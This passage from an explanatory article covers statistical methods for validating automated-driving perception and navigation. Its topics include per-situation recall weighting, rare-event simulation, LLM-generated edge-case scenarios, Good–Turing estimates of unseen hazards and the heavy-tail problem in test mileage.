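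Patel and Jung leave the estimate of this correlation to later work and repeat their test with each recording counted as one observation. Only 5 of the 240 cases then had a decision, all of them "applicable" on nuScenes at the exploratory limit of 10 per cent. The researchers needed 299 scenes to choose a threshold at 1 per cent, but had only 68 on nuScenes. On KITTI they had 20 to 22 recorded drives, too few even for the 10 per cent limit. Even 150 may be too high a count of independent recordings for nuScenes, because some scenes come from the same continuous drive and share a car, day and weather.

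The drop from 168 decisions to 5 reflects the small size of the datasets far more than the performance of the detector. No transfer failed when the researchers counted recordings instead of frames, but with so few recordings, almost none could have failed or passed. The frame-level failures are still a reasonable warning. In a further check, Patel and Jung kept whole recordings together when dividing the data but still counted frames, and every transfer that had failed on at least four of the five divisions again failed on at least four.

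A manufacturer can calculate how many recordings it needs before sending out its test cars. It can also record rare conditions more often than they occur on the road, since a test in rain only needs rain recordings. Those extra recordings would distort an overall average unless it weighted them.

### Weighting each situation by how often it occurs

Patel and Jung require the detector to meet the limit in every condition. If each frame belongs to exactly one condition, as it does for weather, the overall average can't exceed the worst condition's average, so the limit holds for any mix of weather. Checking this requires a full set of recordings for each condition, however rare.

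Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that keeps a separate estimate for each situation and also combines the estimates according to how often each situation occurs. A situation is a combination of conditions, such as fog at dawn. For each one, the method counts the objects that the detector found (r) and missed (s) and calculates

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

estimated recall = r / (r + s + 2) + 0.5 × uncertainty

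This is the same as adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the data. With no data, the estimate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1, and both change as data is added. If the car's software assigns a probability of 80 per cent to fog and 20 per cent to clear weather, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss for fog and 0.2 of a miss for clear weather.

Herd and colleagues tested a camera detector on BDD100K, a public driving dataset. The results for people were as follows:

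| Situation | People annotated | People found | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The poor result in fog barely affects the pooled figure. Even if the detector had missed all 22 people there, pooled recall would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points.

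Herd and colleagues weighted the recall in each situation by how often that situation occurs. The overall recall was still 0.653 because the frequencies came from the same images. Its uncertainty was about 21 times that of the pooled estimate because it now included the uncertainty from situations with little data and from how often each situation occurs. The recall would also change if the manufacturer used frequencies from the roads where it sells its cars.

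In Herd and colleagues' results for fog at dawn, 5 of 22 people were found, which gives a standard 95 per cent interval for recall of about 8 to 45 per cent. The whole interval is below the 65 per cent recall for clear days. This suggests that performance in fog at dawn is worse than the paper's description of it, as a case where performance appears adequate but needs more testing. The interval assumes that the 22 people are independent cases, but several of them may have been in the same image.

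The prior matters most where there is hardly any data. The test images contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method gives a recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, which avoids concluding from one miss that the detector never finds trucks in fog. But the 0.33 comes entirely from the imaginary hit that the prior adds, so it should not be used as a measured rate.

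The frequencies also need care, because conditions can depend on each other. In its general form, CUBICS multiplies separate beliefs about weather and lighting as if they were independent. Suppose fog makes up 1 per cent of driving and dawn or dusk 10 per cent. Multiplying gives 0.1 per cent for both together, but if half of all fog occurs at dawn or dusk, the true share is 0.5 per cent, five times as much. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that, under ISO 21448, teams should account for a similar dependence between scenarios and triggering conditions. For example, low sun may coincide with rush hour, when more vehicles are standing in the road.

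Adding conditions quickly multiplies the number of situations. Hawkins's simplified list for a stop-sign detector gave 1,728 combinations. If each needs 667 independent recordings to choose and test a threshold at 1 per cent, a team would need about 1.15 million in total. Herd and colleagues acknowledge this growth and suggest grouping the situations in a hierarchy. They also note that misses may cluster within a situation, for instance among people in dark clothing at night, and that the combined estimate does not account for situations that nobody has encountered or thought of.

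### Random driving and directed search

According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, ISO 21448 also requires teams to use statistics-based testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough. This is difficult, according to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023), because teams must determine how much rare cases add to the residual risk even though nobody can anticipate all of them.

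Random driving measures that contribution directly. A test car on ordinary routes meets unlisted conditions about as often as customers will, so its accident rate includes them without anyone having to name them. The drawback is the long distance required. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) notes that most of the distance contains no rare scenario. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, suggests testing for 3 to 10 times the expected interval between critical accidents, which means up to a billion miles if the interval is 100 million. The lower end of his range matches the 3/α rule. For a limit of one fatality in a billion hours, *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) calls for a multiple of a billion test hours. A million cars driving day and night would take about four months to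 complete three billion hours, and strictly speaking the result would apply only to the software version they were running.

Directed search finds failures much faster, because engineers or algorithms choose situations where the car is likely to fail. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues argue in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019) that tests meant to expose failures should follow from a hypothesis about where failures lie, such as at the extremes of speed or distance. They note that without such a hypothesis, nobody can show that sorting tests into categories is better than picking them at random.

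A directed search does not by itself give a failure rate, because the share of its scenarios that end in a collision depends on how the engineers chose them. To relate its estimate to real driving, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) first specifies a probability distribution over traffic conditions, then estimates how often a safety measure falls below a threshold under that distribution.

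A standard way to do this is to simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then give them less weight in the estimate. The invented detector misses one stationary vehicle in 200 in low sun and one in 10,000 otherwise, and 2 per cent of approaches have low sun. A team simulates 10,000 approaches, with low sun in 5,000 of them instead of the 200 expected in ordinary driving. It can expect 25 misses in low sun and 0.5 in the other approaches. Each miss in low sun gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and every other miss gets 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The weighted total is 1.98 misses in 10,000 approaches, which is the correct overall rate. But the team can weight only the conditions in its model, so if the simulator has no white trailers, the estimate leaves out the misses they would cause.

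Koopman makes the same objection to simulation and closed test tracks, which test only situations somebody has thought of. One proposal is to have software generate the scenarios.

### Rare scenarios written by language models

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used two language models on a laptop to invent difficult test scenarios. They tested a simulated robot that had learned by trial and reward to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in the right order while avoiding obstacles. The procedure ran in a loop:

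1. One language model reads descriptions of the room, the robot, the safety requirements and the task, and writes four scenarios. Each specifies the positions of up to 10 obstacles and 20 tiles.
2. A second model criticises each scenario, and the first model revises it.
3. The robot attempts each scenario 50 times in simulation.
4. If the robot completes the task in 45 or fewer of the 50 attempts, collides more than 24 times, or visits on average less than three-quarters of the tiles, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it writes ones that differ from its recent work.

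Hodge and colleagues compared this loop with two random generators, one placing 1 to 10 obstacles and the other 5 to 10. Each method produced 512 scenarios, on which the robot made 25,600 attempts. The robot completed 82.0 per cent of the attempts with the first random generator and 79.6 per cent with the second. It completed fewer with the language models' scenarios and collided more often. In the worst scenario, a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, it collided 89 times in 50 attempts and ran out of time in 15 of them.

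The models' scenarios covered a narrower range of possible layouts. They usually had the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, often in regular shapes such as circles, lines and diamonds. Hodge and colleagues expected this and recommend using both kinds of generator, with random scenarios for breadth and the models' for difficulty.

The comparison doesn't establish how much the language models contributed. The random generators used about half as many tiles on average as the models and fewer obstacles, and a layout with more of both is usually harder. A random generator that always placed 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer comparison. Some of the models' scenarios also exceeded the limit of 10 obstacles, so failures in those scenarios fall outside the conditions the test was meant to cover. The robot's typical reward was higher in the models' scenarios even though it failed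 more often. This result is unexplained, but Hodge and colleagues suspect that the loop sometimes made a difficult scenario easier when generating a similar one.

The study describes a newly found failure as moving a scenario from "unknown and hazardous" to "known and hazardous". Only the particular layout had been unknown, since the task description had already asked for complex obstacle patterns and obstacle walls. A language model, like a human expert, might well suggest a white trailer in low sun but probably not the grey hatchback at noon. The study also tested navigation rather than perception.

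A team also cannot turn the failure rate of generated scenarios into a risk, because nobody knows how often the layouts occur. Hodge and colleagues state that their framework has no absolute measure of coverage. Finding many failures shows that the system has weaknesses, and finding none after a long search is mildly reassuring, but neither result shows how many failures remain undiscovered.

### Estimating what remains from what is new

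The rate at which a test fleet meets new kinds of problem gives some information about those it has not met. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies a statistical method for this, Good–Turing estimation, to the deployment of machine-learning systems. The basic estimate is

share of future cases that will be of a new kind ≈ N₁ / n

Here n is the number of cases so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If we remove one case at random, the probability that it was the only one of its kind is N₁/n. Such a case would look new to someone who had only the remaining cases. The next case is in nearly the same position, so the probability that it is of a new kind is about N₁/n.

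Suppose a fleet has recorded 400 hazardous misses of 60 kinds, and 20 of those kinds occurred only once. The estimate is 20/400, so about 5 per cent of future misses will be of a kind the team has not seen. If the fleet has a hazardous miss every 10,000 kilometres, it will meet a new kind about every 200,000 kilometres.

A related formula, Chao's lower bound, estimates the number of unseen kinds as at least N₁² / (2N₂), where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. If 20 kinds occurred once and 10 occurred twice, the estimate is that at least about 20 kinds remain unseen. *Blind-Spot Mass* extends the basic estimate to kinds that have occurred too rarely to support a claim about reliability, as fog at dawn had in the CUBICS test.

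Hauer and colleagues ask how many traffic scenarios a team must record before it has probably seen every type and can stop recording. Since nobody knows the unseen types, they add a hypothetical one with a chosen probability and simulate how long it takes to appear. For 95 per cent confidence, a type that makes up one in 1,000 scenarios requires about 3,000 samples, one in 10,000 requires about 30,000, and one in 100,000 requires about 330,000. The first two figures match the minimum-sample formula, which gives 300,000 for the third.

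If a team fixes its list and then records 3,000 more independent scenarios without finding a new type, the same formula limits the combined rate of all unseen types to about one in 1,000 scenarios. That limit is weak for safety, because if a scenario lasts ten seconds, a car could still meet an unlisted type about every three hours. Hauer and colleagues' types are also manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or emergency braking. Their list could be complete without anyone having noticed the white trailer, because approaching it would count as ordinary emergency braking.

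All these estimates depend on what counts as a kind. If the team treats every exact scene as its own kind, every kind occurs once and the team will estimate that 100 per cent of future cases will be new. If it puts all 400 misses under "missed vehicle", no kind occurs once and the estimate is zero. A useful grouping lies between these extremes and should probably put misses together only if one fix would deal with all of them.

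### A very long list of very rare problems

Koopman uses two cases to show how much depends on whether the unseen problems are few or many. In both, a car has one unsafe surprise per million miles, and the manufacturer tests it for a billion miles and fixes everything it finds.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each kind | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
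| Result of the test | Each kind appears about 10 times | About 1 per cent of the kinds appear |
| After the fixes | With luck, no surprises remain | One surprise per 1.01 million miles |

The manufacturer sees about 1,000 surprises in both cases, but in the second its engineers fix almost 1,000 separate problems with hardly any effect on safety. They would have to drive about 69 billion miles to halve the rate of surprises, compared with 69 million in the first case.

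This is the heavy-tail problem, in which many very rare events together make up a large share of the risk. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that, because of this problem, simply driving until the system fails and then fixing each failure could fall short. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the point to SOTIF. If triggering events have a heavy tail, a manufacturer may not be able to afford to find enough unknown hazardous scenarios, even if all its evidence on the known ones is good. It is uncertain whether road hazards follow such a distribution, and Koopman puts a question mark after the claim on his slide.

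The discovery estimates can at least distinguish his two cases. With 100 kinds, almost certainly none would occur exactly once, and the estimate of what remains unseen would be close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would occur once and 5 twice. Good–Turing would then estimate that 99 per cent of future surprises will be new, which is correct, and Chao's formula would give 98,000 unseen kinds, close to the true 99,000. The estimates are this accurate because every kind in the example is equally frequent. If some kinds are much rarer than others, the true number may be far above Chao's bound.

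Grouping the surprises too broadly would hide the warning. If the engineers sorted the same 1,000 surprises into 20 classes, such as "missed vehicle in bad light", each class would contain dozens of cases, and they would estimate that nothing new remained. Their progress reports would look the same as in the first case, with a long list of fixed problems and no new classes.

Koopman's arithmetic assumes that each fix removes one kind of surprise, but some fixes remove many. An independent sensor with different weaknesses could detect thousands of kinds of vehicle that the system had missed, and a detector retrained on white trailers may also find more white vans. But retraining can introduce new misses. To find out whether a fix was broad, the manufacturer has to count surprises again in random driving. At one surprise per million miles, observing another 1,000 would take a billion miles,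 or more if the fix had made surprises rarer.
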